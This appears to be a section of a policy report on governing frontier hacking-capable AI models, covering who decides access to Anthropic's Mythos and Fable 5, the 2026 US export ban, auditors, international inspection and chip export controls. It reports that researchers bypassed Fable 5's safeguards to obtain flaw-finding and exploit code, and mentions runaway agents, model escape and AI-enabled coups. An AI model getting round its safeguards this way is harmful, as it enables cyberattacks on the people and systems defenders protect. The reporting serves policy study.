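| Evidence that filters and monitors also cover internal tests and contractors | An inspector can send harmless trial requests through each channel the developer discloses. |
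| The names of all outside organisations running the model with safeguards off | Those named can confirm it. A missing name may never come to light. |

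## Deciding who counts as trustworthy

Even if a developer answered all those requests honestly, someone would still have to decide whether the answers were good enough. That could be the company that built the model, a national government, an outside examiner or an international body. Anthropic and the American government both made such decisions about the Mythos models in 2026, which provides some evidence of how companies and governments behave in this role. The nearest evidence for an international body is the record of nuclear inspection.

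A judge may have to decide who can hold a dangerous model's weights, or only who can use the model through an account. Almost all the public disputes of 2026 were about use, although a mistake about who holds the weights would be much harder to undo.

| Judge | Expertise | Access to evidence | Conflict of interest | Acceptance by those judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Knows its own model best | Full for its own systems, slight for its customers' | Sells the model, and may compete with applicants | Good among those it admits, poor among the rest |
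| A national government | Strong in intelligence agencies, thinner elsewhere | Good at home if companies cooperate, poor abroad | Wants hacking tools for itself and success for its own firms | Companies at home mostly comply, allies complain, rivals refuse |
| Outside examiners | Strong, but few people have it | Whatever a contract or law allows | Often depend on the company for access or fees | Fairly good |
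| An international body | Would have to recruit from companies and states | Whatever member states allow | Members pursue their own interests | Potentially the widest, if the great powers join |

### Anthropic's choice of who could use Mythos

Anthropic began Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with eleven named partners, including Google, Cisco, Nvidia, the Linux Foundation and two large security companies, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks (Anthropic, 2026). About 50 organisations had access to Mythos Preview at the start. Choosing these partners made sense for defence, because a repair to a widely used operating system protects everyone who installs it. By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 further members, who would have to meet Anthropic's conditions.

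Anthropic knew the model better than anyone else and could decide fastest who should have it. It knew much less about the security of the organisations it dealt with, as the break-in through one of its vendors showed. It also had business interests in the choice, because two of the partners, Amazon and Google, had invested billions of dollars in it and supplied it with computing power. A small security firm competing with CrowdStrike had to work without the model, while CrowdStrike had access to it. None of this proves that Anthropic chose badly, but the small firm could appeal only to Anthropic.

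The European Union complained most loudly, because none of its institutions had access. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* links the exclusion to White House concerns about sharing Mythos more widely, so Anthropic may not have made the decision alone. OpenAI had given EU authorities its most advanced cyber model days before. Paul Timmers, a professor at KU Leuven and former European Commission official, told the magazine that selective distribution creates "a bottleneck for access to this power".

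Anthropic then declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as promising that the EU would get access to Mythos "if needed" once its AI Office gained enforcement powers in August.

By 1 June Anthropic had decided to admit ENISA, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The agency had waited almost eight weeks. If open-weight models follow the frontier by four to seven months, as AISI estimated, the wait used up between a quarter and nearly half of the time European defenders could expect before open-weight models caught up.

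Anthropic has since replaced invitations with applications. Security teams can apply for one of three levels of access, which is fairer to firms the company had not thought to invite. Anthropic still sets the conditions and decides who meets them.

### The American review order

President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), signed on 2 June, gave the government a part in these decisions. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", with the help of a classified test of hacking ability. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and they can choose those partners together with the government.

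The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. Industry had also fought over the length of the review. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some companies wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm.

The NSA understands real attacks better than almost any civilian body. But a voluntary review gives it evidence only about developers who come forward, and careless developers have the most reason to stay away. If the NSA published its test, developers could train their models to do well or badly on it, but while the test stays secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the agency treats companies alike.

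The NSA's work also includes breaking into foreign computer systems. Thirty days of exclusive access to a model that finds unknown flaws would help with that, and the agency kept the flaw that EternalBlue exploits secret for years. But the order calls for limits on how the government may use the models it receives. Whether those limits hold will depend on people outside the NSA being able to check them.

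### The 18-day ban on foreign users

A week after the order, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, while a small number of Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company received a government letter barring all foreign nationals from both, including those living in the United States and Anthropic employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

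The letter was a private notice that the recipient needs an export licence. The Commerce Department has often sent such notices to companies selling chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), but never one this broad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, identifies two legal grounds:

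- A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- An export regulation allows the department to require a licence when goods or technology might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Both grounds were weak. The department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had taken the view that using cloud software was not. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it had none. A regulation about particular countries was also a weak basis for a ban on Canadians. An Anthropic customer with employees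 in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the rule on Mythos 5. About 100 organisations regained access to the model, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Four days later he lifted the remaining controls, ending a standoff that lasted 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July.

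Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the most detailed account of why the ban began and ended. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and all eight that it tested on the exploit could write it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. The company still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but blocks harmless requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and quick warnings about ways around its safeguards. According to the Financial Times, Lutnick cited similar promises in his letter as his reason for lifting the ban.

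Anthropic had an interest in playing down the bypass. But it says that researchers at CAISI, part of Lutnick's own department, tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If that is true, the government's technical experts would probably not have recommended the ban.

A short halt was still defensible. On a Friday evening officials could not know how far the bypass reached, and a halt is easier to reverse than a cyberattack. But banning foreigners was a poor way to impose one, because an American criminal could have used Amazon's technique as easily as a foreign criminal, and Anthropic may have needed its foreign engineers to help fix the problem.

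*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and that OpenAI agreed, calling it a short-term step. This weakens the suspicion, held by many people, that the government was acting on a grudge against Anthropic. The suspicion is understandable, since the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year (Arab News, *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order*, 2026). Two leading American developers had each needed the government's consent to sell a new model widely, less than a month after an executive order that disclaimed licensing.

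Anthropic wants Congress to give the government the power to block unsafe releases, under clear rules that apply to every developer. It has also proposed a way of scoring bypasses that would help such a law work. The score would reflect how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's technique would presumably have scored low, since weaker models could do the same things. Anthropic is drafting the scheme with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, so a regulator should test it before adopting it.

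### How allies responded

Allied governments concluded that Washington could switch off their AI. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed "overreliance on certain models" and said it was never good to have only one option, as Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports. Regnier said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Techstrong.it's *Sovereignty backlash follows US calls to block Mythos access in Europe* quotes the Finnish MEP Aura Salla, who accepted that the United States had genuine security concerns but objected to building Europe's technology on access that a foreign government could switch off overnight.

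European researchers disagreed about how Europe should get access to capable models. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run its own. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Mythos and should secure access by contract, backed by investment in data centres and credible trade threats. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen pointed out that Europe lacks the large data centres and electricity it would need.

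Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, compares the embargo to the American response to Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, when Kerry was acting commerce secretary. President Obama reassured Americans that a surveillance programme did not apply to them, which alarmed people in other countries. Kerry counts some 46 countries already spending public money on about 135 AI projects of their own, and he expects the embargo to encourage more.

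Those projects are the ban's most serious drawback for non-proliferation. Each one that succeeded would create another holder of dangerous models, and a hurried national project might well have weak security. Something similar happened with the atomic bomb. In 1946 Congress ended nuclear cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the American weapon. Within months the British government decided to make its own, which it tested in 1952. The effect would be slower with AI because Europe is short of chips and power, and a reliable promise of access might prevent much of it.

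That promise has not come. In July, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the administration was still blocking allies from the most powerful models while criticising Europe for having no strong AI industry of its own. A government worried about the spread of these models should want its allies to use American models and feel no need to build rivals.

### Testing bodies, embedded evaluators and auditors

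Governments can get technical advice from outside their intelligence agencies. Britain's AISI has put its budget at about £66 million a year. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI. On those figures the British body had about eight times as much money, although most of the leading models it tests are American. The money mainly pays for the skilled people who build tests such as Zero Energy, which cost little to run.

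Neither body can compel a developer to hand over a model or delay a release. Both work through agreements that the developer can end. In June CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards, but Lutnick decided when to lift the ban, and under the executive order the NSA's director formally judges a model's abilities. The European Commission's AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the three. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and seek fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's global turnover. Yet Britain tested Mythos Preview in April, while the EU was still asking for access.

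Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside a company for long periods. Amodei proposed them in his September essay and committed Anthropic to accepting them, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Wijk and colleagues did a short version of this when they spent six days at OpenAI. Evaluators who had been there since May might have seen the early warnings themselves, instead of reading OpenAI's account of them. But evaluators who share an office with the people they judge can come to share their outlook. Critics have long accused the examiners whom American regulators station inside large banks of this. Rotating the evaluators and letting them publish without the company's approval would reduce this risk.

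States can make outside checks compulsory by law. California's frontier AI law of 2025 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, protect unreleased weights and use outside assessors, and to report serious incidents to the state. But legislators removed a requirement for independent audits before passing the law. In Illinois, a bill introduced the same year would make large developers hire an outside auditor each year to check whether they had followed their own safety protocol. The auditor could catch a company breaking its promises, but a company that promised very little could still pass, so an audit law also needs minimum standards.

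Who pays the auditor matters as much as what the law tells the auditor to check. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues tested this with pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported illegal pollution as just within the limit. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers recheck some of the readings. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories then polluted less. A state could do the same for AI by charging developers a fee and assigning the auditors itself. This would be harder to do well, because far fewer people can audit a frontier developer than can measure factory pollution.

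The White House accord of 29 September 2026 adds publicity but does little to compel companies. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a responsible board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored a damning audit would break no law. It may mainly serve to get boards and auditors used to the work before a legislature requires it.

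### An international body

An international body that judged trustworthiness would depend even more on what others chose to show it. Throughout the 1980s, for example, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while the government ran a secret weapons programme, partly at one of those sites. The agency later gained wider rights of access, but only in countries that agreed to them.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, think inspection of AI is nearly hopeless because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and an inspector has nothing to count. (They disclose that an AI model, Claude, largely wrote that part of their paper.) Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, think by contrast that the development and deployment of frontier AI can be limited in ways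 outsiders can verify and audit. Each view is partly right, because inspectors could not follow every use a state makes of a model, but they could check how fast data can leave a server or how quickly staff respond to an alarm.

Testing for hacking ability would create a new danger because the testing body would have to handle working exploits, and its staff would come from countries that spy on one another. The body could lower the risk by running its tests on the developer's premises and reporting only whether the developer passed. In the late 1990s, American, Russian and IAEA engineers worked on equipment for inspecting nuclear warheads that took secret measurements and showed the inspector only a red or green light.

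Agreeing on who controls the body would be harder. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Dodge and Hochberg regard as a way for Beijing to write the rules. Kerry would rather work through the G7, which excludes China, and the existing network of national safety institutes. If both plans went ahead, there could be two bodies judging who is trustworthy, each ignored by half the leading developers. A less ambitious body that collected incident reports and maintained a common set of tests would need less trust, and national governments could make the final judgements using the same evidence.

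### Identity and conduct

Whoever decides which applicants are trustworthy can judge them by identity, such as whether they come from an allied or a rival country, or by conduct, measured against a standard that anyone can meet. In June, officials mixed the two. They responded to a weakness in a company's safeguards, which is a matter of conduct, with a ban based on nationality, then lifted the ban when the company improved its conduct.

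Identity is quick and cheap to check, and it offers some evidence of intentions, which no security audit can measure. But it is a poor guide to carelessness. Snowden was an American citizen with a security clearance. The label of ally has also become less stable, since Axios reports that the White House now judges partners by how they can help the United States win the AI race.

Two hypothetical laboratories have each built a model that can hack as well as Mythos. The first, in California, has lost track of some copies of its weights, switches its monitors off during tests and has never practised stopping a runaway agent. The second, in Shanghai, keeps a few well-guarded copies, has hardware limits on outgoing data and stops any test within minutes of an alarm. Under the illustrative figures used earlier, the Californian laboratory has a 30 per cent chance of a serious accident or theft each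 year and the Shanghai one has a 5 per cent chance.

Someone in Washington who judges the two laboratories by identity would approve the one in California and reject the one in Shanghai, while someone who judges them by conduct would do the opposite. With both operating, the chance of at least one serious failure is 33.5 per cent a year. Removing the Shanghai laboratory would cut that to 30 per cent, and removing the California one would cut it to 5 per cent. The American government can also close or reform the laboratory in California, but not the one in Shanghai. Someone who judges by identity therefore approves the laboratory that causes most of the danger, even though it is the one Washington could more easily deal with.

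This leaves out what the Chinese state might do with a well-guarded model, so a Shanghai laboratory could pass every test of carefulness and still be dangerous to other countries. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* imagines three ways Beijing might handle such a model. In one, a Chinese laboratory gives its best version only to the government, keeps it secure and sells the public a weakened one. The state then uses the full version to attack countries with weaker defences, including Paraguay and eventually much of Europe. The scenario is fiction, but one of its writers thinks this kind of secrecy is the most likely outcome and gives it a 45 per cent chance, while colleagues give it 10 to 20 per cent.

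Suppose that, in the example, there is also a chance *q* each year that the Chinese state deliberately uses the Shanghai model to cause serious damage. The Shanghai laboratory's total risk is then 1 − 0.95 × (1 − *q*), which equals the Californian laboratory's 30 per cent when *q* is about 26 per cent. Someone who thinks deliberate misuse is less likely than that should worry more about California. This comparison treats all serious failures as equally bad, so someone who considers a Chinese attack much worse than an accident would put the break-even point lower.

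The American government could very likely take over the Californian model and use it for its own attacks. A consistent judge would also consider that danger, and other countries have to, even if Washington does not.

Conduct should decide who may hold a model's weights, but identity can count in deciding which customers may use its hacking capabilities. Every laboratory, including American ones, should have to meet the security standard. A government may still refuse to let a foreign army use an American hacking model, even if that army's servers are secure.

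Conduct rules need an exception for defenders who could never meet a high standard. The June executive order is meant to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities use covered models where appropriate. Many of these organizations need the help because their security is too weak to pass any serious review. A trusted company could run the model for them and send them the repairs, so they would never hold the weights or use the attack functions directly.

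### Objections to any such judge

Critics of the arrangement point out that whoever judges trustworthiness is usually a competitor. Anthropic sells models, and the American government wants American companies to win. The complaint that led to the June ban came from Amazon, which is Anthropic's investor, supplier and partner but also develops its own models. Amazon was right to report what it found, and a rule that excluded everyone with an interest would exclude most of the people who understand these systems. Dividing the work among separate bodies would be a better protection. The Commerce Department received the complaint, imposed the ban and decided when Anthropic had done enough to end it. An independent body could have tested the bypass, and a court or tribunal could have heard a quick appeal.

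Another objection is that the policy could divide states as the NPT does. The treaty recognises as nuclear powers only states that tested a weapon before 1967, so India, which first tested in 1974, could never join as one. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, soon to become India's foreign minister, condemned this division as "nuclear apartheid". An AI policy could avoid a fixed list by admitting any developer that meets the standard, but most countries would still be kept out, because only rich companies and states have the money and staff that RAND's higher security levels require. The division would be easier to accept if countries without the weights were guaranteed use of the models for defence, and if each restriction expired on a set date unless the judge showed that it was still needed. Expiry dates also suit this policy because a restriction loses most of its value once freely available models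 catch up.

Concentrating these capabilities could also threaten liberty in the countries that hold them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that exclusive access to powerful AI could help a small group seize power, because leaders would need fewer soldiers and officials to cooperate. A government with sole use of a superhuman hacking model could read its opponents' messages or disable their organisations. Spreading the weights widely would remove the monopoly, but it would also arm criminals and create more places from which a model could escape.

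Separating use from possession also helps here. A few well-guarded sites could hold the weights while several independent institutions used the models, including opposition-led state governments, courts and security teams at news organizations. Logs that the executive could not alter would let a legislature see how the government used the models. These protections would be weakest in a country whose courts and legislature were already weak.

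A scholar of cyber governance at Fudan University warned in an opinion article for Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that the language of arms control could be used to "entrench existing technological disparities in international rules". The suspicion has a basis, since Dodge and Hochberg openly want the United States to deny AI to China "as broadly as possible", and the June ban treated every foreigner as a risk. But Beijing is reportedly considering its own limits on foreign access to Chinese models.

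The Fudan scholar also accepted that AI agents are dangerous whichever country makes them, citing the July break-in at Hugging Face. He proposed that both countries report incidents, test whether agents exceed their permissions and keep emergency channels open. The United States would lose little by testing his suspicion. It could publish a security standard and announce which American laboratories had failed it. If only foreign laboratories ever failed, that would confirm his suspicion.

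Sceptics in Washington think any such offer is naive. Dodge and Hochberg write that Beijing "intends to cheat". They argue that American courts would hold American companies to an agreement, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored it. They cite Soviet violations of arms treaties, and the Soviet Union did seriously violate some of them. It signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly built the world's largest biological weapons programme.

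The argument is much stronger against relying on Chinese promises than against judging laboratories by their conduct. A judge who approves only what inspectors have seen doesn't need to believe anyone's promises, and a laboratory that refuses inspection doesn't get approved. American laboratories need to meet the standard even if no Chinese laboratory ever does, because their models are the ones China would most like to steal. But approval has to give laboratories something they need. A Chinese laboratory with its own chips and customers could do without it, unless the judge's government controlled something else that the laboratory needed.

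## Enforcing limits on chips, copying, access and open release

Most laboratories need advanced AI chips and cannot make their own, so control over chips is a government's strongest leverage over a developer that would ignore a bad security review. But a capability can also spread through a model's answers, customers' accounts and published weights, and chip controls do little to prevent this.

### The chip supply chain

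Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Three Berkeley professors writing in Mint point out that shipping one of these machines takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and that ASML gets its mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that halting production of new AI chips would require monitoring only a few key suppliers. That is plausible, but monitoring suppliers would not address the millions of chips already in use.

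Because nearly every advanced chip factory depends on American tools, the United States claims authority over chips that foreign factories make with them. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip policy in President Biden's National Security Council, explained the history in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, a podcast debate with Sebastian Mallaby. The first Trump administration used this authority in 2020 to cut off one company, Huawei. In October 2022 the Biden administration used it to deny certain chips to all of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces these rules, added controls on high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. AI chips need this memory to keep their processors supplied with data.

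Chip controls mainly obstruct one of the five routes to a dangerous capability, independent development. They also slow distillation slightly, because training a model on copied answers still requires chips. They do almost nothing to stop someone who steals or downloads a finished model from running it. A single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, can just hold a terabyte of weights, and export agencies will not find every server that small.

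China also has leverage over the supply chain. It had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until late November 2026, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures that month after Washington tightened its chip rules again.

### H200 sales to China

American policy on selling chips to China has changed several times. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits, and in July it allowed them again. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that BIS set in January 2026. Exports to China could not exceed half of what American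 customers received, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the buyers had to follow screening procedures. Washington also charged a 25 per cent tariff as the chips passed through the United States. Nvidia still could not sell its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips to China.

Few H200s reached China at first. On 14 July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing then became the main obstacle, because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the first limited deliveries arrived in August. The American allowance for each company was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

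On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping these chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth of licensed products of that generation in the previous quarter. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* adds that, according to Reuters, around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. At roughly $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy only about 80,000, so either most of the chips in Hong Kong did not count as sales in that quarter or the estimate is too high. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so however many chips are there, they have already passed the point that Washington controls, and Beijing now decides where they go.

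The vetting of buyers has also been poor. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* relays a New York Times investigation of New Matrix, an approved buyer whose owners had ties to a private equity firm under American restrictions. New Matrix's listed address was an empty building, which a visit could have revealed. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up approvals, a claim that is difficult to check.

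### Smuggled and rented chips

Smugglers usually buy chips through a company in a permitted country and send them on. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced a case in which a network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, after replacing their labels with those of a fictitious company. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, a wide range because outsiders can see little of the trade.

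Evidence of evasion can come from finding the chips or from examining AI models. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* mentions banned Blackwell chips discovered in a data centre that China Telecom used. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese open-weight models, suggesting that their developers had trained them on Blackwell chips. These patterns are useful evidence but do not prove smuggling, because the developers might have rented the chips abroad.

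Until November 2026, renting AI chips was widely thought to be legal. McGuire said DeepSeek could train its next model entirely on Microsoft's, Amazon's or Google's cloud without breaking any law. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there began serving Chinese customers.

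A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November now restricts this business. It applies to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. Under the main test, as described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips are for a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives such companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. The limit is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia,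 Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned and the seller reports the sale.

Most of the enforcement falls to private companies. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the seller has to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who indirectly owns them. If the data centre will not answer questions about this, the seller must resolve that warning sign before going ahead. The rule also covers data centres that take on Chinese customers later, and renting through an intermediary. But a determined customer can hide behind several shell companies, and New Matrix passed a review by the government itself.

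A limit of 750 chips still allows a good deal of work. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on a version of the H100 made for China. A customer with 750 similar chips could repeat that run in about five months. McGuire and Mallaby both think DeepSeek's published figures understate the true cost, and V3 was far weaker at hacking than Mythos. But 750 chips would be plenty for a developer that wanted to distil a model or run a large number of hacking agents.

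A customer could also avoid the rule by renting just under 750 chips from each of several unconnected data centres, because the rule counts data centres together only if they are linked to share work. Training one model across distant sites used to be impractical because chips must constantly exchange results, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are perhaps a hundredth of the size of a leading model, so this weakness will matter more if the methods keep improving.

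The rule may not survive in court. As with the June ban on Anthropic's models, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is claiming a power over remote use that it earlier said it did not have. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill in Congress to grant it that power. BIS now says that its 2023 rules prohibited such rentals all along, which surprised companies that had spent years building data centres in the belief that the rules allowed them. BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided.

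The announcement describes the target as data centres in third countries, so Chinese companies may still be able to rent from data centres inside the United States. McGuire saw one advantage in this, because Washington could order the cloud company to cut them off. Mallaby replied that the company would first have to know which accounts were Chinese.

The same rule removed an export classification for AI model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025. The government had never enforced the classification, so removing it has little immediate effect. But the government has tightened its control of chips while dropping the only export category written for model weights, which are far easier to smuggle than chips.

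### Checking where chips are and what they run

Many proposals for an international agreement depend on knowing where chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals and finds that seven include a registry of chip locations, while only one restricts cloud access for countries outside the agreement. Inaccurate entries would make a registry less useful, so engineers have proposed having each chip provide proof of its location.

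One way to check a chip's location is to time a signal's round trip. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key built into its hardware, and the server times the reply. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be at most 100*t* kilometres away. Suppose a chip is registered in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from a server in Singapore. A reply within 10 milliseconds proves the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. From Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, the reply would take at least 26 milliseconds.

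A smuggler can delay a chip's reply to the server but cannot make the signal travel faster than light, so the chip can be made to seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's key and puts it in another machine near the server. A chip that stays offline gives no location, but its failure to reply is a reason to inspect it. Nvidia said in late 2025 that it had built software of this kind for customers who wanted it. A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require location checks for exported chips.

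A location check would have caught the labels in the smuggling case, but it would not show who is renting a chip in Malaysia or what they are training. Some other designs would require a chip to get regular permission to keep running, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests withholding that permission from chips that end up in the wrong country. But according to *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), most such enforcement mechanisms are still policy proposals that engineers could not yet build. They would also give Nvidia, or whoever issued the permissions, the power to switch off customers' computers, which foreign buyers are unlikely to welcome after the June ban on Anthropic's models.

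If rival states did not trust the chips' own reports, they would have to use cruder methods, and *The Closing Window* describes two. States could let inspectors see everything that runs on their chips, but this would expose military and commercial secrets. As a last resort, they could disconnect the chips and let the other side confirm that the power is off, but they would then also lose the income from running models.

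### Whether the chip controls have failed

Mallaby supported the 2022 controls and now thinks they have failed. His main evidence is the quality of Chinese models. In the podcast with McGuire, he estimated that China's developers were three to six months behind after more than three years of restrictions, and in a later interview he said eight months. He thinks smuggling and renting have undermined the controls, and he told McGuire that only about three American officials were checking goods bound for China. When he visited Huawei, its founder Ren Zhengfei described at length how a data centre can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Mallaby also thinks the controls had a hidden drawback, because China had little reason to help Washington keep AI away from terrorists while Washington was trying to hold it back.

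McGuire estimates that Huawei would make at most about 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even on the most generous assumptions, which is too little for stacking Chinese chips to help much. He says Nvidia's best chip was about five times as good as Huawei's, and that Huawei's own plans imply a 17-fold gap within two years. He expects the controls to hurt China more as frontier training grows, and thinks that by 2027 or 2028 it may not have enough compute to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. Chinese companies also complain of a shortage. The Indian Express reports that when the rental rule came out in November, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China".

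Both men can be right about their own evidence, because China is short of chips and Chinese developers have still produced good models soon after American ones. The earlier formula for catching up with less compute implies that an actor with 4 per cent of the leader's compute would need 1.8 years to match today's frontier if training efficiency improved six-fold a year, and 1.2 years if it improved 16-fold. AISI measured a lag of only four to seven months for open-weight models. The comparison is crude, because it compares one company's yearly output with another's and a country can concentrate its chips in a few laboratories. But the gap is large enough to suggest that Chinese developers owe much of their speed to imported or rented chips and to copying.

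The controls therefore seem to slow China without stopping it, and closing the leaks might add a year or so. That would matter a great deal to defenders, whose head start is now only months long. Mallaby concedes that the controls slow China "a bit" and would not give them up for nothing. McGuire's forecast for 2027 and 2028 is uncertain, and it assumes that Washington doesn't let companies sell China large numbers of chips in the meantime, though it had already licensed them to do so.

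Neither position deals much with criminals, who do not train frontier models. McGuire responds that the best open-weight models come from China, so holding China back also delays when criminals can download better models. This argument is sensible as long as Chinese developers publish their best work.

### A pause on chips that can train models

In October 2026 the Berkeley professors writing in Mint proposed a different use of the supply chain, a "hardwired pause" in which factories worldwide would stop making chips that can train frontier models. They would still make chips that can run approved models quickly but are impractical for training new ones.

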